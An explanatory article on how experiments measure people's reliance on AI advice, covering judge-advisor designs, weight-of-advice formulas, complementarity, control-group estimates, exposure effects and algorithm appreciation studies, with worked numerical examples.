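# Measuring reliance on AI advice in randomized decision tasks

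## How an advice experiment works and what it measures

When people use AI advice to make decisions, the results depend on how good the advice is and which advice they follow. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study which advice people follow through randomized experiments. They give people tasks whose answers the researchers know, show them an AI's recommendation, and measure how much it influences their final decisions. The field calls this reliance. Most of its methods and much of its vocabulary come from older research on how people use each other's advice.

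In each trial of an experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), an online worker reads a profile from US census data that lists a person's gender, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly hours. She predicts whether this person earned more or less than $50,000 a year, which is her initial answer, and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. The screen then shows the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and she picks out the features the explanation mentions to confirm that she has read it. She then gives her final answer, either keeping her first prediction or changing it. She does this for 50 profiles.

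Other participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Across all three tasks, 64% of initial answers were right. The AI was right in 70% of cases. In the income task, participants with one AI advisor got about 70.6% of their final answers right.

### The parts of the experiment

Advice researchers call this kind of experiment a judge-advisor design, where the judge is the person who makes the decision and the advisor is the source of the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba used the sequential version, in which the judge gives an initial answer before seeing the advice. A concurrent design shows the advice together with the task, so there is no initial answer.

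The task needs a known right answer, which here comes from the census record. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single right answer. Experimenters can still measure how far advice moves people on such questions, but they cannot tell whether the move was an improvement.

The advisor in the income task was a decision tree, a small model that makes its prediction through a series of splits on the features in the profile. Tsuchiya and Baba trained a large set of these trees on 500 cases and kept only those that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right. They used a language model, GPT-4o, only to put the reasons for each prediction into sentences. This setup gives the experimenters control, because they know the advisor's exact accuracy and which of its recommendations are wrong.

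Random assignment lets researchers draw causal conclusions. To test whether several AI advisors help more than one, Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned participants to see one, three or five. In the income task, these groups had 30, 30 and 28 people. Because the groups were random, a difference in final accuracy larger than chance would produce suggests an effect of the number of advisors rather than differences between the people in each group. Other experiments randomize whether people get advice, or which AI they get it from.

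Experiments also differ in how they pay participants. In experiments on human advice, participants usually earn more when they perform better. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), an experiment in which people answered exam questions with a chatbot, paid five dollars plus ten cents per right answer, so that participants would want the answer as a real user does. Tsuchiya and Baba paid a flat $5.50 for about 50 minutes. They screened out careless participants (348 of 365 remained), but a person on flat pay loses no money by copying the AI or ignoring it. Reliance measured this way may partly reflect how little effort people wanted to make.

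### From human advisors to AI advisors

Papers usually cite Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995) for the design. Until then, research on decision making had paid little attention to how people use advice. According to Xiaoxi Chang's thesis *Is It Best to Have It All* (2014), Sniezek and Buckley called for studies that "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations". Bonaccio and Dalal's *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006) reviewed the early literature. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), covered the later literature, with 143 articles from 2006 to 2020. About four fifths of these articles report laboratory experiments.

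Kämmer and colleagues describe a typical advice experiment. Participants answer a set of quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and then revise their estimates. They cannot choose whether to receive advice. Participants and advisors have not interacted before and do not expect to interact again, and the whole decision takes minutes.

These experiments use two kinds of task. In a judgment task, the judge estimates a quantity, such as the sales of a product or the probability of an event. Researchers can then compute the weight of advice, which is the change from the initial estimate to the final estimate divided by the distance from the initial estimate to the advice. In a choice task, the judge picks from a list of options. Options have no numerical distance between them, so researchers instead count how often the final answer matches the advice (the agreement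 rate) and how often a judge who first disagreed changes to the AI's answer (the switch rate).

Xiaoxi Chang reports a classification of advice into five types: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information about the options, help with how to decide, and emotional support. People responded best to neutral information. Research on AI advice has mostly used recommendations for one option, which the judge can accept or reject and which are the easiest type to score.

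Researchers could replace the human advisor with a machine without much change to the procedure, because the judge had often known the advisor only as an opinion on a screen. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) was an intermediate step. It used simple perceptual judgments and "virtual" advisors whose informational profiles the experimenters had set in advance. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin describe the structure of AI-assisted decision-making as very similar to the judge-advisor design and use the older findings as hypotheses.

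How well those findings transfer is less settled. The best-known finding is that people discount advice, giving their own opinion more weight than the quality of the advice warrants. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health claims, holds that such effects carry over to artificial advisors, but that people lose more trust in an agent after wrong advice than in a human after an easily identifiable mistake. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) cites growing evidence that people use advice from artificial and human advisors to the same degree. Both claims can hold if people start out using both advisors equally and then lose more trust in the machine when it errs. However, both papers are summarizing earlier work here, not reporting their own tests.

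### Reliance, trust and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and researchers measure it by comparing people's answers with the advice they received. Either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may put high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, without ever having assessed its advice, and that a person who distrusts a system may still have to rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* other reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and finding out what it can do.

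Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI had seemed more intelligent than themselves, and compared the ratings with how often each person had switched to the AI's answer. Among people with a single AI advisor, the correlation was weak in all three tasks and never statistically significant. The groups of 26 to 30 people were too small to reveal anything but a fairly strong link, so this doesn't prove that attitude and behaviour are unrelated. Still, the weak correlations make it risky to use a questionnaire instead of counting what people did.

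Reliance also differs from accuracy. In the income task with one AI advisor, final answers matched the AI's in 86% of cases (43 of 50), and participants were on average almost exactly as accurate as the AI. The average participant therefore rejected the AI's advice about seven times. Because the task had two options, rejecting wrong advice always gave the right answer, and rejecting right advice gave the wrong one. The seven rejections must therefore have been split about evenly between right and wrong advice to leave accuracy nearly unchanged. With the same 86% agreement, accuracy would have been 84% (42 of 50) if all seven rejected answers had been wrong, and 56% (28 of 50) if all seven had been right.

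### Why the AI's own score is not enough

In that calculation, the AI always scores 70%, but the person using it can score anywhere from 56% to 84% while agreeing with it equally often. Testing the model alone cannot show which of these outcomes will occur, because it does not measure which advice people will reject.

With a chatbot, the problem starts earlier because the person also decides what to ask. Chang and colleagues measured the effect on 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. They had two language models, GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, answer every question 50 times, and had people answer the same questions both unaided and in conversation with one of the models. They randomly assigned which model and questions each participant got, and whether the participant had to attempt an answer before using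 the chatbot.

When the models worked alone, GPT-4o led by 25 percentage points on average. When people used them, the lead shrank to 9 points for participants who used the chatbot from the start and to 5 for those who first answered on their own. A model's accuracy on a single question was also a poor predictor of the accuracy of people using that model. The correlation was about 0.45, while Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had followed the same distribution. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether people had answered first.

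The conversations suggest that users affect accuracy in two opposing ways. A benchmark gives the model the full question with all its answer options, whereas users introduce ambiguity, which lowers accuracy. But users also sometimes catch a model's mistakes, and the weaker model makes more mistakes for them to catch. Both models are now well out of date, so the sizes of these gaps are not a reliable guide to current systems. Both influences exist regardless of the particular models, but only an experiment with people can measure their net effect.

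An evaluation of AI advice therefore needs three scores on the same cases: the accuracy of the person alone, of the person with AI, and of the AI alone (the AI-alone score). The difference between the first two gives the benefit to the person. Complementarity is a stricter standard. It requires the person with AI to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone:

accuracy(person with AI) > max[accuracy(person alone), accuracy(AI alone)]

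Suppose a person scores 64% alone and the AI scores 70%. If the person's final accuracy with advice is 67%, they have gained three points but scored three points less than if they had copied the AI every time. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with GPT-4o, where people with the model did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than the model alone.

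The AI-alone score depends on how the tester poses the question. When Chang and colleagues allowed the models to reply only with the letter of an option, as many leaderboards do, the models' scores differed from the accuracy of people with AI by 21 points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer freely. A fair comparison must also use the advice that participants saw. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, participants saw advice from three different decision trees, so their 73.7% accuracy should be compared with that of the trees' majority vote. Because that vote can score above the 70% of a single advisor, beating one advisor doesn't by itself show complementarity.

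### How researchers run these experiments in practice

Raees and Papangelis surveyed experiments that go beyond counting agreement and ask whether people relied on the right advice. They searched two databases for work from 2018 onwards, got 729 results and kept 22 peer-reviewed studies, leaving out experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. The 22 studies therefore come from the part of the field that is most careful about measurement, and they probably show the field's practice at its best.

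In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. In 45% of the studies, the tasks had no connection with the participants' expertise. Samples were fairly large, averaging about 309 people, but a large sample does not make crowd workers' guesses about recidivism informative about judges' guesses. Seven studies used simulated AI, meaning advice that the experimenters had scripted to look like a system's output. Twenty used a sequential design and four a concurrent one, with some using both. Sequential designs were more common because most of the measures can't be calculated without an initial answer.

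There is no agreed measure of reliance. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported over-reliance (following wrong advice), but only eight reported under-reliance (rejecting right advice). About ten used a newer pair of scores, calculated only from cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. The choice of measure can change how the same behaviour is scored. If a person and the AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the older scoring counts this as over-reliance, while the newer pair excludes it because the advice changed nothing. Two studies may therefore report different amounts of over-reliance even though their participants behaved in much the same way.

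## When the person's own answer is recorded

A person whose final answer matches the AI's advice may have followed the advice or may have already held that opinion. To tell which, the experimenter needs to know what the person would have answered without the AI. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own answer. The level is undefined when the two are the same. Experiments differ in whether they obtain the person's own answer and in how obtaining it affects what the person does next.

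### Three designs

In the sequential design, each person answers a case before and after seeing the advice, so the experimenter can compute the weight of advice, the switch rate, and each person's accuracy at both points.

The two answers can be seconds or weeks apart. Guo and colleagues sketch an experiment in which 200 people judge 20 defendants on their own and then again with an AI's help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from a colonoscopy experiment in which endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips, then diagnosed them again with AI advice at least two weeks later. After two weeks, people are less likely to remember their first answer and defend it. But a doctor may diagnose the same clip differently the second time even without advice, and the experimenter would then count that change as an effect of the AI. Measuring how many answers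 change without advice requires a further group that answers twice without it.

The concurrent design shows the advice from the start and records only a final answer. The experimenter can calculate the final accuracy, the agreement rate and, for numerical tasks, the distance between the answer and the advice, but not the weight of advice or the switch rate. If people agree with the AI in 80% of cases, they might have agreed in 80% without seeing the advice, or in only 50%. The design still works well for comparing two kinds of advice, such as recommendations with and without explanations.

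A separate-group design adds a control group that answers the same cases without AI. With random assignment, the difference in accuracy between the groups estimates the effect of the advice. The advised group can see the advice from the start, as people often do outside the laboratory. However, nobody answers the same case both with and without advice, so the experimenter can measure how far the groups differ but cannot tell which people changed their minds.

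### The effect of asking first

Asking for an initial answer may change how people use the advice. They may defend the answer they have committed to, or they may notice a bad recommendation more quickly because they have already worked through the case. Either way, they would rely on the AI less than when the advice arrives with the task. Research on anchoring leads to the same prediction. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to start from that number and adjust too little, so advice should influence them more when it comes first.

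Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested this with 531 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker read 40 short descriptions of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each offender, the worker gave a probability of re-arrest within three years and a yes-or-no prediction. In the first 14 cases, workers had no AI advice and learned the true outcome after each one. In the next 25, they got no feedback but saw the probability from a risk assessment tool, a statistical model whose yes-or-no predictions were right about 66% of the time. In these cases, 260 randomly chosen workers saw the tool's probability together with the description. The other 271 saw it only after giving their initial answers, which they could then revise.

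Participants could earn a bonus of up to five dollars for accuracy in those 25 cases. In the sequential group, only the final answers counted towards the bonus, but Fogliato and colleagues did not tell participants this. This matters in any sequential experiment because a person who knows that the initial answer earns nothing can enter anything, and the later correction will look like heavy reliance on the AI.

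The results went against the prediction. In the sequential group, initial probability estimates were on average 18.8 percentage points away from the tool's, and final estimates were 13.3 points away. In the concurrent group, estimates were 16.1 points away. Because assignment was random, the sequential group's initial estimates show roughly where the concurrent group would have been without the tool. Compared with that baseline, the advice moved estimates 5.5 points closer to the tool when people had answered first, but only 2.7 points closer when they had not. A researcher with only the sequential data would have reported about twice as much movement as occurred when the advice came with the case.

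The yes-or-no predictions differed from the tool's in 34.6% of cases in both groups, and accuracy was almost identical, at 57.6% in the sequential group and 57.4% in the concurrent one. The order of questions therefore affected one measure of reliance but not another, even though both came from the same people judging the same cases.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who saw the tool's number at the outset (the concurrent group) wanted to show that they were not just copying it, while those who had already given their own estimate (the sequential group) felt free to change it. They also suggest that answering first may have let people notice how close the tool was to their own view, so that they trusted it more. The questionnaires do not support this, since 79% of the sequential group and 77% of the concurrent group reported trusting the tool. Showing people a number and then asking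 for their estimate again may also prompt them to revise it. The sequential group reported revising their probability estimates in 59% of cases, against 36% in the concurrent group.

Several weaknesses make it risky to generalize from this experiment. Half of all assessments took ten seconds or less, and roughly 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check. The statistical tests also treated different predictions by the same person as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Other experiments had different results. Fogliato and colleagues found that their groups did equally well, but they report that an earlier study of risk estimates by Green and Chen found higher accuracy among people who had answered first. In the ChatBench experiment, the gap between users of the stronger and the weaker chatbot was smaller when people had answered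 first, as one would expect if answering first made them depend less on the model. Asking people to answer first can evidently change measured reliance, but it is hard to predict in which direction for a new task.

### Estimating acceptance from a control group

Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating initial disagreement from other people. Berger and colleagues needed to do this because they were comparing AI advice with a way of combining independent answers across ten datasets, and four of the ten had no initial answers from the advised participants. For each case, they took the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI and calculated how much of that disagreement was missing in the advised group:

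acceptance = (disagreement without advice − disagreement with advice) / disagreement without advice

Suppose the AI predicts that an offender will be re-arrested. In a control group of 100 people, 40 predict the opposite, compared with 25 in an advised group of 100. That is 15 fewer disagreements than the 40 expected, so the estimated acceptance is 15/40, or 37.5%. Berger and colleagues repeated this calculation for every case and averaged the results separately for right and wrong advice.

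The estimate needs the two groups to be alike apart from the advice, which random assignment achieves if the groups are large enough. It is also correct only if there are no "contrarian" decisions, an assumption Wang and Baiocchi (2026) spell out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They call a decision "contrarian" if it would match the AI's recommendation only when the person does not see it, and "yielding" if it would match only when the person does. If five people in the example would have agreed with the AI but reject its answer on seeing it, then 20 of the 40 must have moved towards the AI to leave 25 disagreements. True acceptance is then 50%, but the formula still gives 37.5%.

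Fogliato's sequential group shows how large this error can be. After seeing the tool's probability, participants changed their yes-or-no prediction in 10.2% of cases, but agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%, so about 7% of all answers must have moved to the tool's side and about 3% away from it. Participants had initially disagreed with the tool in 38.3% of cases, which makes the switch rate about 18% (7/38.3). An experimenter who knew only the agreement rates before and after would have calculated just under 10% (3.7/38.3). This is probably an extreme example, because participants saw only a probability and may not have known which yes-or-no prediction it stood for. Contrarian answers should be rarer when the AI makes an explicit recommendation.

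Small control groups can also distort the estimate. In one dataset, on spotting fake hotel reviews, only five people in the control group judged each review. With so few, the advised group will sometimes, by chance, disagree with the AI more than the control group does, which makes the estimate negative. Berger and colleagues set negative estimates to zero. This raises the average, because it removes chance decreases in agreement but keeps chance increases. They also entered zero when the whole control group agreed with the AI, which lowers the average, since those cases contained no disagreement to resolve. Adding up the disagreements over many cases before dividing would avoid both distortions, though it would hide differences between cases.

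If there are no contrarian decisions, comparing the two groups also shows whether people yielded in the right cases. Wang and Baiocchi divide the gain in accuracy by the gain in agreement. If advice raises agreement by 15 percentage points and accuracy by 3, for example, the ratio is 0.2. In a task with two options, every change to the AI's answer either corrects a mistake or introduces one. A net gain of 3 right answers from 15 changes per 100 decisions therefore means that 9 changes corrected mistakes and 6 introduced them, so the AI was right in 60% of the cases in which people yielded.

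### Repeated exposure

All these calculations treat the effect of advice as a single quantity, but a participant who judges 25 cases with an AI gets used to it. She may stop checking its answers, or start ignoring them after she catches a mistake. The effect of advice on the 25th case then depends on what she saw in the first 24.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these influences. As an invented illustration, suppose accuracy on the 25th case is 60% for people who have never had advice, 66% for people getting it for the first time, 63% for people who have had it in every case, and 57% for people who had it in the first 24 cases but not the 25th.

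| Effect | Comparison on the 25th case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | advice every time, against never | 63 − 60 = +3 |
| Immediate | advice for the first time, against never | 66 − 60 = +6 |
| Habituation | advice every time, against the first time | 63 − 66 = −3 |
| Skilling | advice just withdrawn, against never | 57 − 60 = −3 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An experimenter who measured only the global effect here would conclude that the AI helps a little, and would miss that it helped twice as much before people got used to it. The negative skilling effect would mean that people had become worse at working alone.

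An experiment's design determines which of these effects it measures. If each person either always or never gets advice, the difference between the groups is the global effect. In a crossover design, each person works for a while with the AI and for a while without it, in random order. With the numbers above, people who start without the AI score 60% alone, but people who have just lost it score 57%, so the average for unassisted work is 58.5%. If assisted work scores 63% in both orders, the advice appears to add 4.5 points, although its global effect is only 3.

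Other experiments randomize each case, so everyone makes some decisions with advice and some without. Wang and Baiocchi used simple models to work out the error this causes when people's behaviour changes with exposure to the AI. In their model of automation bias, the more people have used the AI, the more often they match its answer, whether it is right or wrong. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time, then of every 100 answers changed to match it, 80 become right and 20 become wrong, a net gain of 60. If advice raises agreement by 10 points at first and by 30 after long exposure, constant advice eventually raises accuracy by 18 points. People who get advice in only half the cases develop half of the 20-point increase that comes with exposure, so their agreement rises by 20 points in total and their accuracy by 12. The experiment therefore misses a third of the effect. If people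 instead tire of the AI's mistakes, the experiment overstates the benefit of constant advice, because people tire less when they get advice in only half the cases. These results come from models, and the size of the error in a real experiment depends on how quickly people's behaviour changes.

The sequential design has this weakness too when advice follows each answer, because from the second case on, the "unaided" initial answers come from people who have already seen the AI's advice on other cases. This was true of Fogliato's sequential group, and it is one reason the group's initial estimates are only a rough guide to where the concurrent group would have started. Guo and colleagues describe an arrangement that avoids this by having participants finish all their initial answers before they see any advice.

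The order of cases can matter for the same reason, since an early mistake by the AI may affect how people respond to its later advice. The evidence is mixed. Because of a programming error, some of Fogliato's participants saw all the cases the tool got right before any it got wrong, and the order made no detectable difference to their trust or reliance. But they got no feedback during those cases, so they had little chance of noticing when the errors began. Fogliato and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which order had no effect on reliance even with feedback. Wang and Baiocchi cite other work in which early mistakes made people more sceptical later.

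Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026, using an AI tool for the search and screening and correcting the extracted data by hand. The typical participant made 28 decisions, but only 51 of the trials examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lingered after the assistance ended. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, some gain it at staggered times and some lose it at staggered times. The design needs many participants because it spreads them over many small groups, and the median trial in the review had only 89. In simulations of automation bias, it needed more than about 175 participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing each case when habits formed strongly, and more than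 about 3,700 when they formed weakly.

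## Weight of advice for numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, an experimenter who has recorded the initial estimate can measure how far the advice moved it. One of the questions in Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*, was the year in which the Suez Canal opened. In his sample question, a student who has guessed 1905 learns that another student said 1830, and may revise the guess. The weight of advice is the share of that 75-year distance that the student covers:

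weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and ends at 110 has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. Keeping the initial estimate gives 0 and copying the advice gives 1. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the initial estimate, so a student who first estimates 1905, sees advice of 1830 and ends at 1890 has a weight of −15/−75, or 0.2.

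### Where the formula breaks down

If the advice equals the initial estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, the weight is unstable. A person who starts at 100, sees advice of 101 and ends at 103 gets a weight of 3, although she may have reconsidered for reasons unrelated to the advice. Adding that case to nine others with a weight of 0.3 raises the average from 0.3 to 0.57.

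Researchers deal with this by leaving out cases in which the distance is small, by setting weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, or both. The second method hides movement away from the advice. A person who moves from 100 down to 90 on seeing advice of 140 has a weight of −0.25, which becomes 0, the same as for someone who ignored the advice. If half the participants react like this and the other half move up to 110, the true average is 0 but the reported one is 0.125. In Yaniv's study, more than 95% of final estimates fell between the initial estimate and the advice, so the method would change few weights. It might change more when the advice comes from an AI that some people actively distrust.

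Researchers can check whether these repairs matter by trying several of them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, before and after seeing advice labelled as coming from a workplace AI, a personal AI or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri recomputed the average weight with four different minimum distances, with and without cutting. For each source, the averages differed by at most 0.03.

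The way they combined the cases mattered far more. When they averaged the weights within each person and then across people, the average weight was 0.38 for the workplace AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. When they used least squares to fit a single weight to all the rounds with each source, the weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The fitted weight is an average in which each case counts in proportion to the squared distance between the initial estimate and the advice. For example, if one case has a distance of 10 and a weight of 0.2, and another has a distance of 100 and a weight of 0.7, the plain average is 0.45, but the fitted weight is almost 0.7 because the second case counts a hundred times as much. The workplace AI came last by the first method and first by the second, though the differences between sources were too uncertain to support either ranking. Anyone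 comparing weights from two papers should first check that both computed them in the same way.

### Decline, adopt or compromise

An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half ignored it and half copied it. These patterns have different effects on accuracy. Suppose that the person and the advisor are equally good, and that their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20. If everyone averages the two estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls to about 14. If people pick one estimate without knowing which is closer to the truth, it stays at 20, the same as with no advice.

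The model in Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, separates these cases by splitting the response into two stages. The person first decides whether to decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1) or compromise. Only people who compromise go on to the second stage, in which they settle on a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight is then

average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising

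If people decline advice half the time, adopt it fully in 10% of cases, and compromise in the remaining 40% with an average weight of 0.5, the overall average weight is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The average would also be 0.3 if everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice. The model separately estimates how a factor such as the advisor's reputation affects each of the three choices and the weight given to advice in a compromise.

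Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three sets of experiments, and in each the weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. The frequency of each response varies a good deal. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites four experiments in which people picked one of the two estimates in nearly half the cases and took the simple average in about a fifth. In a conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues apply the two-stage model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

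### The distance of the advice

Yaniv reported that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their initial estimate. He explained this by analogy with research on attitude change, in which people start to argue against a message or disparage its source as the message becomes more extreme. But he sorted the advice into only three groups (near, intermediate and far), so he could not have seen a different pattern within the near group.

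Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, studied the whole range of distances in six experiments. Weight was low for near and far advice and highest in between. With near advice, people were much more likely to keep their initial estimate, presumably because they saw no real difference to resolve. With far advice, they moved further in absolute terms, but not in proportion to the distance. In an invented example, someone might move 0 units towards advice 2 units away, 12 units towards advice 30 units away and 20 units towards advice 100 units away. The movement grows with distance, but the weights are 0, 0.4 and 0.2.

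This complicates any comparison between two AI systems. Suppose one system's advice usually lies 30 units from people's initial estimates and the other's usually lies 100 units away. The person in this example would give the first system's advice twice the weight of the second's, despite responding to both systems in the same way. To learn how people respond to the source, an experimenter has to show them the same numbers from each system.

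Advice can influence people even when its weight is zero. Schultze and colleagues found that the closer the advice was to the initial estimate, the more it raised people's confidence, even when they left the estimate unchanged. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (2021) proposes measuring how advice changes the probabilities a person assigns to all the possible answers, which would capture changes in confidence as well as in the best guess.

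### The weight that minimizes error

To say that people give advice too little weight, a researcher needs to know what the right weight would have been. Suppose that neither the person nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors have standard deviations σₚ and σₐ. A person who gives the advice a weight of w makes an error of (1 − w) times her own initial error plus w times the AI's. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error is

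(1 − w)²σₚ² + w²σₐ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w* = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₐ²)

If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the AI's have a standard deviation of 10, the optimal weight on the AI's advice is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. The person should still give her own estimate a weight of 0.2, even though the AI's errors have half the standard deviation of hers, because her errors partly cancel the AI's.

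They cancel less if the two tend to err in the same direction, as they may when both work from the same incomplete information. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error gains the term 2w(1 − w)ρσₚσₐ, and the best weight becomes

w* = (σₚ² − ρσₚσₐ) / (σₚ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₚσₐ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ρσₚσₐ is 100, so the best weight is (400 − 100)/(500 − 200) = 1.0, which means the person should copy the AI. At this correlation, her error behaves like the AI's error plus unrelated noise, so her estimate contributes only the noise. If the correlation were higher, the best weight would exceed 1, and she should move past the advice, away from her own estimate. An experimenter who truncates weights at 1 would then lose the best responses. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 for any correlation below 1.

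The table gives the typical size of the final error (the square root of the expected squared error) for several weights in this example.

| Weight of advice | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A weight of 0.3 is too low here, but it would be right if the AI's standard deviation were about 31, the person's were still 20, and their errors were independent. The weight alone therefore cannot show that someone has made a mistake. Showing that also requires the accuracy of both parties and the correlation of their errors. If the true answers are known, the experimenter can estimate all of these from the initial estimates and the advice.

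The person making the decision usually lacks this information. Bednarik and Schultze, who derive the same formula for independent errors, worked out what happens when people misjudge the ratio of the two error variances. In the example above, the AI's variance is a quarter of the person's. If she believes it is three quarters, she gives the advice a weight of 1/(1 + 0.75), or 0.57, and her typical error is 10.3. This is better than a simple average (11.2) but slightly worse than copying the AI (10.0). A weight that is too low by the experimenter's benchmark may thus be a sensible response to a wrong belief about the AI, and telling people how accurate the AI is might correct that belief.

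The formula also assumes one weight for all cases. Someone who knows when her own estimate is unusually good can do better by varying the weight, so a low weight in those cases is not a mistake.

### How much weight people give to other people

In Yaniv's first study, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events and then saw, for each event, an estimate drawn at random from those of 50 people in an earlier study. They earned a bonus for each final estimate more accurate than average. Since the advisors were much like the participants, the natural benchmark is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students were below 0.5. A constant weight of 0.27 would have been right if the advisors' error variance had been 2.7 times the students'. Yaniv reports a similar result from an experiment by Harvey and Fischer (1997), in which people moved 20–30% of the way towards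 the advice.

Yaniv's explanation for why people discount advice is that they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but do not know the advisor's reasons. This predicts that people who know more about a subject will discount advice more, because they have more reasons to recall, and Yaniv found that they did. If his explanation is right, people would also discount an AI's estimate that comes without reasons.

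*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. Nothing else examined independently predicted the overall weight, and the analysis found no effect of age, gender or cultural individualism. A weight of 0.5 is ideal when the advisor and the judge are equally good. If the advisor is much better than the judge, 0.48 is too low, while 0.32 may be about right or even too high for a poor advisor.

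People may also learn from advice in ways that the weight of advice does not measure. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, 2025) found in three experiments that advice, particularly good advice, improved people's initial estimates on later problems of the same type. In the first experiment, people estimated distances between European capitals. A person who notices that her estimates are always higher than the advice may start guessing lower. Her initial estimates then move towards the advice before she sees it, and the formula does not count this movement.

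### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people give a number more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. The researchers showed everyone the same advice and changed only the label. Both labels were honest because the advice was an average of many people's estimates, which can be described as the view of other people or as the output of a simple algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, attributed either to an algorithm or to participants in an earlier experiment. Other participants forecast the chart positions of songs, or how attractive and funny one stranger would find another.

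| Task | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Photograph again, with students | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The researchers call this higher weight algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the average prediction was that people would instead give the human advice more weight, by 0.14.

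The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect and people would have done best to copy it. Participants who were told it came from an algorithm came closer to doing so, but they could not know how good the advice was, though they may have inferred it from the label. In the repeat with students, the human label attributed the advice to one other participant, and it is reasonable to give a single stranger less weight than an algorithm. The experiments show that people expected more from the algorithm, which need not mean that they liked machines.

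In their reanalysis, Himmelstein and Budescu found the difference in the first stage of their model. People were more likely to adopt the advice outright when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but those who compromised between the advice and their own estimate did not give the advice more weight. This held for both lay people and the professional forecasters Logg and colleagues tested. Overall, the professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

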